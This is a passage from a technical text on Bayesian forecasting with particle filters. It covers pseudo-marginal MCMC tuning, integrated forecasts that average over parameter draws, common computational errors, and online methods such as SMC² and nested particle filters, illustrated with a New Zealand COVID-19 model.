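Doucet and colleagues recommend an s of about 1.0 if the chain would move efficiently with the exact likelihood, about 1.7 if it would move slowly, and 1.2 if the forecaster doesn't know, as is usual. Steyn and colleagues give the optimum as 1.2 to 1.3. Leung and colleagues aim for a variance of 0.85, or an s of 0.92, which is the best value when candidates come from the posterior itself. *Large Sample Asymptotics of the Pseudo-Marginal Method* (Schmon, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2018) reviews these rules and one more, an s of 1.8 for small random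 steps when there are many parameters.

All of these rules assume that the noise is normal and equally large at every θ. Schmon and colleagues proved that PMMH behaves as if this were true for long series, provided that the posterior concentrates around one value and the errors become normal near it. For particle filters, they cite an earlier proof that the errors become normal under strong assumptions, and empirical evidence that this holds more widely. The exact target therefore matters little, and any value between about 1 and 1.7 should work.

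In practice, s varies over the parameter space, so forecasters measure it near the peak of the posterior after a preliminary run. *Parameter estimation*, a chapter on the companion website to the epidemic primer by Steyn and colleagues, measured s by running a filter with 10,000 particles 100 times on 100 days of New Zealand case counts, and got a standard deviation of 0.39. With 1,000 particles, the number the primer uses, the 1/N_x rule would give 0.39 × √10, or about 1.24, which is on target. The match is partly luck, because the chapter measured s at a parameter value it describes as probably too low, and a poorly fitting value makes the estimate noisier.

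With a single parameter, the forecaster can avoid PMMH. The same chapter estimates the likelihood at 35 values on a grid from 0.06 to 0.40, multiplies by the prior and scales the results to sum to one. The integrated forecast is then the average of the 35 known-θ forecasts, weighted by these results. The method soon becomes impractical with more parameters, since a grid with 35 values for each of three parameters would need almost 43,000 filter runs.

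### Running a filter at each draw

Once PMMH has produced its draws, the forecast takes a second, much simpler round of computing.

1. Pick N_θ of the retained draws, at random or evenly spaced along the chain.
2. For each draw θ_j, run a filter with N_x particles from the start of the series to the forecast origin, using θ_j throughout.
3. Resample the final particles and propagate each of them one step, still using θ_j.
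4. Draw one observation from the observation density for every propagated particle and put all N_θ × N_x of them in a single pool.

The pool is an equally weighted sample from the integrated forecast, so its percentiles give intervals as before, and the share of the pool above any threshold estimates the probability of exceeding it. The filters in step 2 also return new likelihood estimates, but weighting the draws by them would be a mistake because the likelihood already affects which values PMMH keeps and how often.

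For a density, replace step 4 with an average over a grid of possible outcomes y:

p̂(y_{t+1} = y | y_{1:t}) = (1 / (N_θ N_x)) Σ_j Σ_i p(y | x_{t+1}^{ij}, θ_j)

where x_{t+1}^{ij} is the i-th propagated particle for draw j. Leung and colleagues did this with 300 particles and 5,000 draws of θ. The 5,000 separate forecasts varied more with some filters than with others, but averaging removed nearly all of the difference.

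The second round of filtering is optional. In the original version of PMMH, each filter run also selects one of its simulated state histories, and the algorithm accepts or rejects it together with θ. The last state in a stored history is a draw of the state at the forecast origin, so the forecaster can propagate that state one step and simulate an observation from it. In the long run, these pairs of θ and state come from their exact joint posterior, whereas a fresh filter with N_x particles has a small bias of order 1/N_x. But each stored pair holds only one state, so the forecast is noisier than one that uses a thousand particles per draw. Stored pairs are most attractive when the chain is long and the filter is slow.

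### The primer's run on New Zealand data

Steyn and colleagues applied both rounds to their simplest model of New Zealand's first COVID-19 wave. As in the fuller model described earlier, the logarithm of the reproduction number R_t follows a random walk, here with daily steps of standard deviation σ. This version has no hidden infections. The number of reported cases has a Poisson distribution with mean R_t times a weighted sum of recent cases. They treat the weights as known, so σ is the only static parameter.

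The prior for σ was uniform between 0 and 1. The proposal was normal, with a variance computed from the chain's earlier draws, rescaled by a standard rule, and updated every 100 iterations until it stabilized. The main sampling then ran in blocks of 100 iterations and stopped when, at the end of a block, several independent chains agreed closely and the effective sample size was above 100.

It needed only 200 iterations, which took about 10 seconds on a 2021 laptop. The posterior mean of σ was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.33, and the effective sample size was 171. For the second round, the authors took N_θ = 100 draws of σ and ran a filter with N_x = 1,000 particles for each. They checked these numbers by repeating the whole calculation to see whether the results changed. They mainly wanted to estimate R_t, but the same filters give one-step forecasts if one simulates a case count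 from each propagated particle before weighting it.

An effective sample size of 171 is enough for a posterior mean but not for precise interval limits, because only the equivalent of about four independent draws lies beyond each limit. *Introductory models*, another chapter on the companion website, fits the same model with three chains of 200 iterations. It reports a mean of 0.246 and an interval from 0.166 to 0.359, so the upper limit moved from 0.33 to 0.36 between runs. This difference matters much less for a forecast, which averages over all the draws, than it would for a reported interval for σ.

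### Three draws worked by hand

This model is simple enough that we can check the pooling by hand. Suppose that R_t is known to be exactly 1 at the forecast origin and that the weighted sum of recent cases is 100, so tomorrow's expected number of cases is 100 × R_{t+1}. With R_t fixed, σ affects only the next step, not the filtered state. Take three equally weighted draws, σ = 0.17, 0.24 and 0.33.

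Given σ, the logarithm of R_{t+1} is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², and the number of cases C is Poisson with mean 100 R_{t+1}. The mean and variance of C are then

E[C | σ] = 100 exp(σ²/2)

Var(C | σ) = 100 exp(σ²/2) + 100² exp(σ²) (exp(σ²) − 1)

The first term of the variance is Poisson noise, and the second comes from the uncertain change in R. The last column of the table gives the probability of 200 or more cases, twice the current level.

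| Forecast | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | 200 or more cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.17 | 101.5 | 403 | 20.1 | 0.01% |
| σ = 0.24 (plug-in) | 102.9 | 731 | 27.0 | 0.29% |
| σ = 0.33 | 105.6 | 1,388 | 37.3 | 2.04% |
| Pooled | 103.3 | 844 | 29.1 | 0.78% |

The pooled variance is the average of the three variances, 841, plus the variance of the three means, 3, so nearly all the extra width comes from the average variance. The variance rises faster than in proportion to σ, so the draw at 0.33 adds more to the average than the draw at 0.17 takes away. Pooling raises the standard deviation by about 7%, but it multiplies the probability of 200 or more cases by 2.7. Almost all of that probability comes from the highest draw.

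These three draws exaggerate the effect because two of them are at the ends of the 95% interval, where a real posterior has little probability. The three have a standard deviation of 0.065, compared with 0.049 for the draws on the companion website. With a posterior that narrow, pooling would raise the forecast's standard deviation by only 2% to 3%. For a single well-estimated parameter and 100 days of data, the integrated forecast is hardly wider than the plug-in forecast except far out in the tail.

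### Errors in the calculation

The steps above are short, but several plausible variations on them give wrong answers, usually without any sign that something has gone wrong.

One of them appears in the preprint by Steyn and colleagues, which defines the estimated log-likelihood as the sum of the logarithms of the average weights, divided by T, the number of days, and uses it in the acceptance ratio, where the plain sum is needed. The factor 1/T remains in the published version, although the next equation correctly gives the log-likelihood as a plain sum, and *Parameter estimation* uses the plain sum in its formula and code. Dividing by T raises the likelihood to the power 1/T. With 100 days of data, this would make the posterior of σ almost as flat as its uniform prior. If σ were uniform between 0 and 1 in the worked example, the forecast's standard deviation would be about 97 instead of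 29. The primer's interval for σ, 0.17 to 0.33, is far too narrow to have come from such a flat posterior, so the program evidently used the plain sum.

Computing an interval for each draw of θ and then averaging the limits is another shortcut that introduces error, especially far into the tail. In the worked example, the 97.5% points for the three draws are 145, 164 and 194 cases. Their average is 168, close to the pool's 97.5% point of 171. The 99.9% points are 178, 216 and 282, and their average of 225 is well below the pool's 253. Under the pooled forecast, outcomes above 225 have a probability of 0.28%, almost three times the intended 0.1%.

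Averaging limits does the most harm when the centre of the forecast differs widely between draws. Suppose one draw gives a normal forecast with mean 0 and another gives one with mean 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal forecast with mean 5 and a standard deviation of 1, which is concentrated around a value that is almost impossible under either draw. This leaves out the spread of means, one of the two terms in the variance decomposition.

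Programs usually store log densities because the densities can be too small for a computer to represent, and it is easy to average the logarithms by mistake. Averaging logarithms multiplies the densities together, so an outcome gets a low density if any one draw makes it improbable. For normal densities with a common mean, the result, once rescaled to integrate to one, is a normal density whose variance is the harmonic mean of the separate variances. For log R_{t+1} in the worked example, that gives a standard deviation of 0.22. This is smaller than the plug-in value of 0.24, so the mistake more than cancels the widening from averaging over σ. The correct calculation exponentiates the log densities, averages them, and takes the logarithm of the result. Subtracting the largest log density first and adding it back at the end avoids numerical problems.

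The same mistake can occur when scoring a forecast. The log score of an integrated forecast is the logarithm of the draws' average density at the outcome. The average of the draws' log scores is lower unless all the draws give the outcome the same density, so reporting it instead makes the integrated forecast look worse than it is.

Finally, each parameter draw has to stay with the states that its own filter produced. A program that saves the draws and the final states in separate files, then combines them at random, loses this pairing. In the earlier random walk plus noise example, the next forecast had a mean of 0.54 if the state's shock variance q was 0.1, and 1.24 if q was 1. The larger q goes with both the higher mean and the higher variance, so the correct forecast is skewed upwards. It gives a probability of 0.50% to a next observation above 5 and 0.28% to one below −3. Shuffling the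 states between the two values of q changes these probabilities to 0.34% and 0.39%, which wrongly makes the low outcome more likely than the high one.

Shuffling does not change the forecast's mean or variance in this example, so checking them would not reveal the error. A better test is to run the program on a linear model with normal noise, for which the Kalman filter gives the exact forecast at each θ, and compare the whole distributions.

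### What software does

Forecasting software differs in which of the two forecasts it produces, and even software described as Bayesian can produce a plug-in forecast. For example, PROC SMC, the SAS procedure for sequential Monte Carlo, estimates a posterior distribution for the parameters but forecasts from that distribution's mean or median.

The forecasting function in the structural time series module of TensorFlow Probability, a Python library from Google, takes a set of posterior draws and returns the mixture of the forecasts at each draw. Given a single parameter value, the same function returns a plug-in forecast. The models in that module are linear with normal noise, so a Kalman filter replaces the particle filter, but the averaging over θ is the same. The R package bssm, which fits both linear and nonlinear state-space models, simulates future observations from the stored posterior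 draws of the parameters and the final state, so each parameter value stays paired with its own final state.

A plug-in forecast from a posterior mean also depends on how the program expresses the parameter. The three draws of σ in the worked example have a mean of 0.247, but the mean of their squares is 0.0651, which corresponds to a σ of 0.255. Plugging in the mean variance would give a forecast standard deviation of 28.7, close to the pooled value of 29.1. The probability of 200 or more cases would still be 0.46% instead of 0.78%, because no single value of σ reproduces the heavier tail of the mixture. The posterior median gives the same forecast whether the program uses σ or σ², since the median of σ² is the square of the median of σ, but it also loses the extra width that comes from averaging variances.

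If the documentation is unclear, running the program on a short series will usually show which forecast it computes. With ten independent normal observations and vague priors, an integrated 95% interval should extend about 2.4 sample standard deviations on either side of the mean, and a plug-in interval about 2.0.

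## Keeping the parameter draws current as data arrive

PMMH gives draws from the posterior at a single forecast origin. When the next observation arrives, Bayes' theorem multiplies the posterior by the density that each value of θ gave to it:

p(θ | y_{1:t+1}) ∝ p(θ | y_{1:t}) p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ)

In the epidemic example worked by hand, the draws σ = 0.17, 0.24 and 0.33 had equal weights. Suppose 150 cases then occur, when 100 would have meant no change. The probability of 150 cases was 0.15%, 0.30% and 0.39% under the three draws, so their weights should now be 17.5%, 35.8% and 46.7%. A forecaster who keeps the equal weights will underestimate how much the reproduction number can move.

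The safest remedy is to rerun PMMH on the longer series at every date. This is often practical for quarterly data but rarely for data that arrive every minute, since one run on daily returns took Brown over an hour. The alternatives are faster, but most change the distribution that the forecast averages over.

### Old draws with current filters

The simplest shortcut updates the states and keeps the parameter draws fixed. Brown (2020) calls this the particle swarm filter in *Approximating Posterior Predictive Distributions by Averaging Output From Many Particle Filters*.

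1. Draw N_θ values of θ, either from the prior or from the posterior at some date s.
2. Start a particle filter with N_x particles for each value.
3. At every later date, update all the filters with the new observation and take the plain average of their forecasts.

The filters never exchange information, so they can run in parallel, and no value of θ is lost. Brown repeated the whole procedure 100 times in a simulation with 1,000 dates, and the differences between runs showed no sign of growing over time.

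The paper proves a law of large numbers: as N_θ and N_x grow, the average converges to the forecast averaged over the distribution that supplied the draws. The proof needs a bounded parameter space and filter estimates that vary smoothly with θ. With draws from the posterior at date s, the limit is

∫ p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ) p(θ | y_{1:s}) dθ

This equals the integrated forecast only when t = s. At later dates, the states reflect all the data but the weights on θ do not.

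The paper's central limit theorem has a flaw. It multiplies the error by √(N_θ N_x) and states that the result has a normal limit with a finite variance. But the variance of the error is roughly

A/N_θ + B/(N_θ N_x)

where A is the variance of the exact forecasts across values of θ, and B/N_x is the average Monte Carlo variance of one filter. Multiplying by N_θ N_x turns the first term into A N_x, which grows without limit. The right factor is √N_θ, provided that N_x grows fast enough for the small bias of each filter to vanish. In practice, this means that extra particles cannot make up for having too few draws of θ.

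Brown's 2022 paper adds a theorem about the bias from using an old posterior. It bounds the gap between the two posterior densities at each θ:

|p(θ | y_{1:t}) − p(θ | y_{1:s})| ≤ p(θ | y_{1:t}) + p(θ | y_{1:s})

(The paper writes out the right-hand side using Bayes' theorem.) This inequality holds for any two densities, even if they don't overlap, because the difference between two nonnegative numbers is never more than their sum. The paper's theorem therefore shows that the bias is finite, but not that it is small or that refreshing the draws more often reduces it.

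We can calculate the effect of old draws exactly for independent normal data with a known variance of 1. If the forecaster draws the mean after 10 observations and never redraws it, the forecast variance is still 1.10 after 100 observations, when the current posterior would give 1.01. The 95% interval is only 4% wider than necessary, and it still covers 95% of outcomes because the extra width matches the larger error of an average of 10 observations.

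The same coverage guarantee does not hold for state-space models. The mixture combines states based on y_{1:t} with parameter weights based on y_{1:s}, so it is generally not the correct forecast given either set of data. This mismatch is probably most harmful when the later data are much more informative about some parameter than the earlier data were, such as when a crisis follows years of calm markets.

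### The parameter as part of the state

A particle filter already updates the distribution of the state at every date. Kitagawa (1998) proposed using it to update θ too, by giving each particle its own value of θ alongside its state. Resampling then favours the values of θ that predicted well.

Because θ has no shocks, propagation never creates new values of it. Resampling copies some values and drops others, so the number of distinct values can only fall, a problem called degeneracy. With 1,000 particles of equal weight, one round of resampling keeps about 632 distinct values on average, and 100 rounds keep about 20. Unequal weights make the loss faster.

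In *SMC^2*, Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos (2011) ran such a filter with 100,000 particles on 1,000 simulated daily returns. By about day 700, only one value of θ was left, whereas resampling every day with equal weights would have left about 280 values. The integrated forecast had become a plug-in forecast at a more or less arbitrary value, and the output of such a filter may not warn the user of this. Adding particles only delays the collapse, and an early error about a constant never fades, unlike most errors about the state.

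Kitagawa's remedy was to add a small random shock to θ at every date. This restores variety among the draws, but it also makes the model's parameters drift, so old data gradually lose their influence. In the random walk plus noise model, for example, suppose the observations have variance 1 around a constant mean, and the filter adds artificial shocks with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to that mean. The variance of the estimated mean then stops falling at about 0.01, according to the formula for P given earlier with q = 0.0001. Without the shocks, 100 observations would be enough to reach that variance, but with them the forecaster can't get below it even with 10,000.

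Liu and West (2001) found a way to add shocks without making the distribution of θ wider. Let θ̄ and V be the mean and variance of the current parameter values. Their filter pulls each value towards the mean and then adds noise:

m_i = aθ_i + (1 − a)θ̄

θ_i,new ~ N(m_i, h²V)

The variance of the new values is a²V + h²V, which equals V if a² + h² = 1. With h = 0.1, for example, a is about 0.995. Without the pull, the variance would grow by 1% at every date, or by a factor of 2.7 over 100 dates.

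The full filter in *Particle Learning and Smoothing* (Carvalho, Johannes and colleagues, 2010) also uses the new observation to choose which particles to move.

1. For each particle, compute m_i and a best guess of the next state. Resample with weights equal to the density of the new observation at these two values.
2. Draw a new θ from N(m_i, h²V), and then a new state using that θ.
3. Resample again, weighting each particle by the density of the observation at its new values divided by the density in step 1.

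The shrinkage preserves the mean and variance of θ but not the shape of its distribution. It multiplies the skewness by a³ at each date, so with h = 0.1, the skewness would fall to 22% of its original value after 100 dates if the data had no effect. This affects forecasts because posteriors of noise variances usually have a long right tail, which the shrinkage shortens. The filter also changes each particle's θ without changing its state, which weakens the pairing of parameters and states that an integrated forecast depends on.

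In the same simulation, Chopin and colleagues compared a Liu–West filter of 200,000 particles with SMC², which targets the exact posterior. The Liu–West filter's estimates of the log marginal likelihood, the sum of the log scores of its forecasts, were systematically biased, too high at some dates and too low at others, with a sudden break at day 407, when volatility jumped. Chopin and colleagues attribute the break to forecast tails that were too thin. At day 500, the filter's posterior for mean volatility also differed from the one produced by a long PMMH run.

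This is only one model and one setting of h, but there is no general way to calculate the bias in advance. In *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models*, Golightly, Heaps and colleagues (2025) warn that methods that move parameters artificially can be sensitive to their tuning.

### Running totals in place of stored parameters

For some models, the filter can draw completely new values of θ at every date without changing the model. Suppose we knew the whole path of the state in the random walk plus noise model. With an inverse gamma prior for the variance q of the state's shocks, the posterior of q would also be inverse gamma, with shape and scale

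c + t/2 and d + ½ Σ_s (x_s − x_{s−1})²

where c and d come from the prior. The only things to store are the number of steps and the sum of their squares. Such totals are known as sufficient statistics. Storvik (2002) and Fearnhead (2002) used them in filters whose particles each carry a state and a set of totals. Storvik's version has four steps.

1. Propagate each particle's state, using its current θ.
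2. Weight the particles by the new observation, and resample the states together with their totals.
3. Update each particle's totals with its new state and the new observation.
4. Draw a new θ for each particle from the posterior given its totals.

Particle learning, which Carvalho and colleagues proposed, resamples the particles before moving them rather than after. It resamples with weights p(y_{t+1} | x_t, θ), the density of the new observation given the old state and parameters, and then draws the new state from p(x_{t+1} | x_t, y_{t+1}, θ). This removes particles that fit the new observation badly and moves the rest to states consistent with it. Both densities must have a known form, as they do in the random walk plus noise model.

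The paper argues that resampling first prevents degeneracy in the estimation of θ. Chopin and colleagues disagree, citing numerical evidence that filters with sufficient statistics also degenerate, though possibly more slowly. Their view seems right, because each sufficient statistic is a sum over the particle's whole past, and resampling copies some pasts and discards others. In a filter with 1,000 particles that resamples at every date, all the particles will typically share the same states from more than about 2,000 dates back, even if the weights are equal. Changing the order of the steps changes the weights but does not restore the discarded pasts.

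This form of degeneracy is harder to notice, because step 4 still gives every particle a different θ. The law of total variance shows what is missing:

Var(q | y_{1:t}) = E[ Var(q | x_{0:t}) ] + Var( E[q | x_{0:t}] )

The outer mean and variance are over all state paths consistent with the data. If the particles share nearly all of their past, the draws of q reflect the first term but almost none of the second, so they are too concentrated and centre on whichever path happened to survive. Both terms shrink like 1/t, so a longer series does not make the missing part relatively smaller. The missing part is largest when the observations are noisy, which is also when θ is hardest to estimate.

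The approach works best when the series is short relative to the number of particles, and it requires a model with suitable totals. The simplest New Zealand epidemic model has them because σ depends on the path only through the squared daily changes in log R_t. Brown's 2022 stochastic volatility model, in which returns affect later volatility, does not have them.

Sometimes the forecaster can choose a model that has sufficient statistics for its parameters. In *Sequential Bayesian inference for stochastic epidemic models of cumulative incidence*, Whitaker, Golightly and colleagues (2024) replaced a continuous-time epidemic model with one in which the numbers of infections and recoveries in each short interval are Poisson. With a gamma prior, the posterior of the recovery rate then depends only on the total number of recoveries and the total time that people spent infectious. The replacement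 adds an explicit approximation, which the user can reduce by shortening the intervals.

### Reweighting and rejuvenating the draws

The filters in the particle swarm already compute p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ), the factor needed to update the weights on θ. *Nested particle filters for online parameter estimation in discrete-time state-space Markov models* (Crisan and Míguez, 2013) describes an earlier method by Papavasiliou that updates the weights this way, using a fixed set of draws from the prior. The method targets the right posterior but soon has few useful draws left. In the New Zealand example, about 160 of 1,000 prior draws of σ would fall inside the 95% posterior interval. With three parameters, each narrowed as much as σ, only about four draws would fall inside all three intervals.

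Iterated batch importance sampling, which Chopin introduced in 2002, replaces the draws when too few of them matter. The usual measure is the effective sample size of the weights ω^m:

ESS = (Σ_m ω^m)² / Σ_m (ω^m)²

The effective sample size equals N_θ when all the weights are equal and 1 when one draw has all the weight. For the three draws of σ after the day with 150 cases, it is 2.65. If it drops below a threshold, often half of N_θ, the algorithm resamples the draws and moves each one with a Metropolis–Hastings step. This step leaves the current posterior unchanged, so the copies made by resampling separate without any artificial noise.

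The 2002 method needs exact likelihoods, so it works mainly for models that a Kalman filter can handle. SMC² estimates the likelihoods with particle filters instead. It starts with N_θ parameter draws from the prior, each with a weight of 1 and its own filter of N_x particles. When an observation arrives, SMC² goes through these steps.

1. Update every filter with the new observation. Its average particle weight estimates p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ^m).
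2. Multiply each ω^m by this estimate.
3. Compute the effective sample size. If it is above the threshold, wait for the next observation.
4. Otherwise, resample the draws, keeping each θ together with its filter and its likelihood estimate for the whole series.
5. Apply a PMMH step to every draw, which requires a new filter run on all the data from the first date. Then set all the weights back to 1.

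The covariance of the draws can guide the proposals in step 5 because it shows how wide the posterior is in each direction. For a long series, the forecaster can start with draws from a PMMH run on early data instead of draws from the prior.

SMC² is exact in the same sense as PMMH, and for the same reason. As N_θ grows, the weighted draws converge to the true posterior for any fixed N_x. But a small N_x makes the weights erratic and the moves unlikely to be accepted, so Chopin and colleagues let N_x grow during the run. In their simulation, they began with 100 particles and added more whenever the acceptance rate of the moves fell below 20%. All five runs needed more particles around day 400, when volatility jumped.

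Moves become rarer as the series grows, because each new observation changes a well-informed posterior less. If the posterior is normal and its mean shifts by a typical amount, the effective sample size for a single parameter halves by the time the series has tripled in length, but for three unrelated parameters it halves when the series has grown by only a third. An outlier can trigger a move at any time, so the longest delays may come when the forecaster most wants a quick answer.

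Each move has to go back through all the data, which is why Chopin and colleagues call SMC² "sequential but not an on-line algorithm". In their 2026 paper on macroeconomic models, Chopin and colleagues do use the word "on-line", but explain that they mean a single forward pass through the sample, not bounded computation per observation. Their version also handles months in which some series come out later than others, by updating the equations for the series already published without filling in the missing values.

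### The integrated predictive density from the same run

SMC² delivers the integrated forecast with hardly any extra work. Let W_t^m be the weights at date t, scaled to sum to one. The forecast density is then approximately

p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}) ≈ Σ_m W_t^m p̂(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ^m)

The terms p̂ are the likelihood estimates from step 1. Before y_{t+1} arrives, the same formula with hypothetical values gives the whole forecast density.

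It may seem that filters with few particles would bias this estimate, but they don't. In the limit of many draws, the weighted pairs of θ and the filter's random numbers u follow the joint density from the PMMH proof, which equals

p(θ) m(u) p̂(y_{1:t} | θ, u) / p(y_{1:t})

Multiplying p̂(y_{1:t} | θ, u) by the next likelihood estimate gives the filter's estimate for the series up to t + 1. The mean of this over all the random numbers is p(y_{1:t+1} | θ), because the estimate is unbiased. Averaging over the prior then leaves

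p(y_{1:t+1}) / p(y_{1:t}) = p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t})

Each filter's forecast would be biased on its own, but filters whose likelihood estimates are high by chance get larger weights, which offsets this bias. The forecast density therefore converges to the exact density as the number of parameter draws N_θ grows, for any number of state particles N_x.

The forecast must use the weights from before the update. In the example with 150 cases, the old equal weights give that outcome a probability of 0.278%, which is the correct forecast. The updated weights would give 0.314%, because they already favour the draws that gave 150 a higher probability. Using the updated weights raises the probability of the actual outcome whenever the draws give it different probabilities, which makes the forecast look better than it was.

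Running SMC² for several models gives their log marginal likelihoods at every date, which shows how the models compare over time. Chopin and colleagues did this for three volatility models on 753 daily returns of the S&P 500, and the ranking shifted after a large jump in volatility around day 550.

### Nested particle filters

SMC² has to go back to the first observation because each new value of θ must have a matching filtered state. Crisan and Míguez avoid this by keeping each new value so close to the old one that the old filtered state is still nearly right. Their nested particle filter has the same two layers as SMC², but it processes each observation in only four steps.

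1. Jitter each θ, which means changing it slightly at random.
2. Propagate the state particles that belonged to the old value, using the new one.
3. Weight the state particles by the new observation, record their average weight, and resample them.
4. Resample the values of θ with probabilities proportional to these average weights, keeping each θ together with its state particles.

The method does not use past data again, so the work per observation stays constant. The same average weights also give the predictive density, as in SMC².

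One way to keep the jitter small is to change only a few values of θ at each date, possibly by a lot. With 1,000 values, the theory allows about 32 changes per date if the aim is to control the mean absolute error, but only about one if it is to control the root mean squared error. The other way is to change every value by a tiny amount, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/N_θ to control the root mean squared error. In both cases, the jitter shrinks as N_θ grows, whereas the Liu–West filter adds noise of the same relative size however many particles it has.

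The paper proves that the error at any fixed date is at most of the order of

1/√N_θ + 1/√N_x

Both numbers must therefore grow for the error to vanish, while SMC² needs only N_θ to grow. The proof assumes that θ lies in a bounded range, that the observation density is positive and bounded, and that the filtered distribution changes continuously with θ. An observation variance that can get arbitrarily close to zero would break the second condition. The constants in the bound may also increase with time. A follow-up paper, *Uniform convergence over time of a nested particle filtering scheme* (2016), covers convergence that holds equally at all dates, which a filter needs to run indefinitely.

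With a finite N_θ, jitter acts much like Kitagawa's artificial shocks. In the example of a constant mean observed with variance 1, shocks with a standard deviation of 1/N_θ stop the posterior variance from falling below about 1/N_θ. With 1,000 values of θ, the filter's posterior after 10,000 observations would then be no narrower than the exact posterior after 1,000. This loss of precision usually has little effect on forecasts, because 1,000 observations already determine a mean very well. It matters more for parameters about which each observation provides little information.

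If the jitter is too small, however, the values of θ may not be able to follow the posterior when it moves a long way, as it can early in the series or after an outlier. Crisan and Míguez recognise this trade-off but don't give a rule for choosing the best amount of jitter. They tested the filter on about 40,000 time steps of a noisy Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, and it estimated the parameters accurately. They considered this series too long for SMC².

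Chopin and colleagues suspect that no method can track θ and the whole path of states while keeping both the Monte Carlo error and the work per observation constant. The table shows what each method gives up.

| Method | What the forecast targets | Main error besides ordinary Monte Carlo noise | Does it revisit past data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMMH at every date | Integrated forecast | None | Yes, at every date |
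| Particle swarm filter | Average over an old posterior | Outdated weights on θ | Only to refresh the draws |
| θ in the state, no noise | Integrated forecast | Collapse onto one value of θ | No |
| Kitagawa's noise | Forecast from a model with drifting θ | Old data lose influence | No |
| Liu–West filter | Forecast from a model with moving θ | Distorted shape of the posterior | No |
| Storvik's filter and particle learning | Integrated forecast | Shared past states make the draws of θ too concentrated | No |
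| SMC² | Integrated forecast | None | Yes, at each rejuvenation |
| Nested particle filter | Integrated forecast, as N_θ and N_x grow | Jitter and slightly mismatched states | No |

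## What the computation costs

Most of the computation in a particle method goes into moving particles. One move means drawing a new state for one particle and weighting it. The number of moves does not depend on the computer, so it is a convenient way to compare methods, although it ignores resampling, memory use and differences in simulation time between models.

### Counting particle moves

When an observation arrives, a plug-in forecast requires updating one filter, and an integrated forecast with stored parameter draws requires updating N_θ filters, one per draw. Refitting the parameters by PMMH takes far more computation because each of its M iterations runs a new filter through the whole series. The table shows the computation required at one forecast origin with t = 1,000 observations, N_x = 1,000 particles, N_θ = 100 draws and M = 10,000 iterations.

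| Task | Moves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Update the plug-in filter | N_x | 10³ |
| Update the filters at stored draws | N_θ N_x | 10⁵ |
| Start new filters at new draws | N_θ N_x t | 10⁸ |
| Refit by PMMH | M N_x t | 10¹⁰ |

Averaging over 100 stored parameter draws takes 100 times as much computation as plugging in a single estimate, but a refit takes 100,000 times as much as the averaging. Even if the forecaster refits only once every 100 dates, refitting requires an average of 10⁸ particle moves per date, a thousand times as many as updating the stored filters.

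A plug-in forecast also needs an estimate of θ. If that estimate is a posterior mean from PMMH, computing it already takes the 10¹⁰ moves, and the integrated forecast adds almost no computation. The integrated forecast takes much more computation only when the plug-in forecast uses a point estimate that is quick to compute, such as a maximum-likelihood estimate from a few hundred filter runs.

### Many forecast origins

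Over T dates, the plug-in filter costs N_x T moves and the stored filters cost N_θ N_x T. Refitting by PMMH at every date costs

M N_x (1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ M N_x T² / 2

For T = 1,000, this is 5 × 10¹² moves. With N_x fixed, doubling the length of the series quadruples the total. But N_x also has to grow roughly in proportion to t, so the computation for one refit is proportional to t², and the total for refitting at every date is proportional to T³.

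SMC² avoids most of this repetition by moving its parameter draws only when their weights become too uneven. An ordinary date takes N_θ N_x moves. Rejuvenating the draws at date t takes a further N_θ N_x t moves for each PMMH step, the same order that Golightly and colleagues give. But rejuvenations become rarer as the series grows. If they happen each time the series has grown by a factor r, their dates, counting back from T, are T, T/r, T/r² and so on, which add up to T r/(r − 1). With the growth of one third worked out earlier for three unrelated parameters, the sum is 4T.

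With N_θ = N_x = T = 1,000 and one PMMH step per rejuvenation, the whole run therefore takes at most about 5 × 10⁹ moves, with 10⁹ for the ordinary updates and 4 × 10⁹ for the rejuvenations. This is half as many as the single PMMH refit in the table takes, and the run provides a forecast at all 1,000 dates. If N_x grows in proportion to t, the total is of order N_θ T², one power of T less than for repeated PMMH. Real runs take more moves because outliers trigger extra rejuvenations and each rejuvenation often needs several PMMH steps.

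The total computation is spread unevenly across dates. At t = 1,000, an update with a rejuvenation takes about 1,000 times as long as one without. If an ordinary update takes a tenth of a second, one with a rejuvenation takes about 100 seconds, which hardly matters for daily data but could be too long for prices that change every second.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose the forecaster has stored draws and can afford C = N_θ N_x moves per date. Let g(θ) be some feature of the forecast at θ, such as the probability of 200 or more cases. V_θ is the variance of g(θ) over the posterior, and V_x / N_x is the Monte Carlo variance of one filter's estimate of it. With independent draws, the average over all the filters has variance

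V_θ / N_θ + V_x / (N_θ N_x)

and a bias of about b / N_x for some constant b. The second term of the variance equals V_x / C however the forecaster divides the budget, while the first falls as N_θ rises. The variance alone therefore favours as many draws as possible with very few particles each, and only the bias prevents this. Adding the squared bias to the variance and minimising over N_x gives

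N_x = (2 b² C / V_θ)^(1/3)

With eight times the budget, the forecaster should double the particles and quadruple the draws.

A pilot run can estimate all three constants. Running each filter twice with different random numbers separates V_x from V_θ, because the two runs at one θ differ only through particle noise. Repeating the calculation with the same draws and twice as many particles halves the bias, so the average change estimates b / (2N_x).

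The answer is different if the forecaster has to pay for the draws as well. Suppose PMMH spends A moves on each effectively independent draw, and the forecaster then runs a new filter at that draw through all t observations. Ignoring the bias, the best number of particles for the new filter is

N_x = √( A V_x / (t V_θ) )

If PMMH uses 1,000 particles and needs 20 iterations per independent draw, A / t is 20,000. With V_x / V_θ = 62, the value for the upper 97.5% point in the epidemic example below, the formula gives about 1,100 particles. Using that many particles in the filter at each draw is reasonable because obtaining the draw already takes so much computation.

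For draws from a chain, N_θ in these formulas should be the effective sample size. In the New Zealand example, the chain has an effective sample size of 171, so taking 1,000 draws from it reduces V_θ / N_θ no further than 171 independent draws would.

### Why tail quantiles need many draws

The epidemic example worked by hand, in which 100 cases would mean no change, shows how fast the requirement grows. Here a log-normal posterior for σ replaces the three draws. Its median is 0.241 and its standard deviation on the log scale is 0.197, which closely matches the mean and interval on the primer's companion website. With this posterior, the integrated forecast gives about a 2.5% probability of 169 or more cases and a 0.1% probability of 242 or more.

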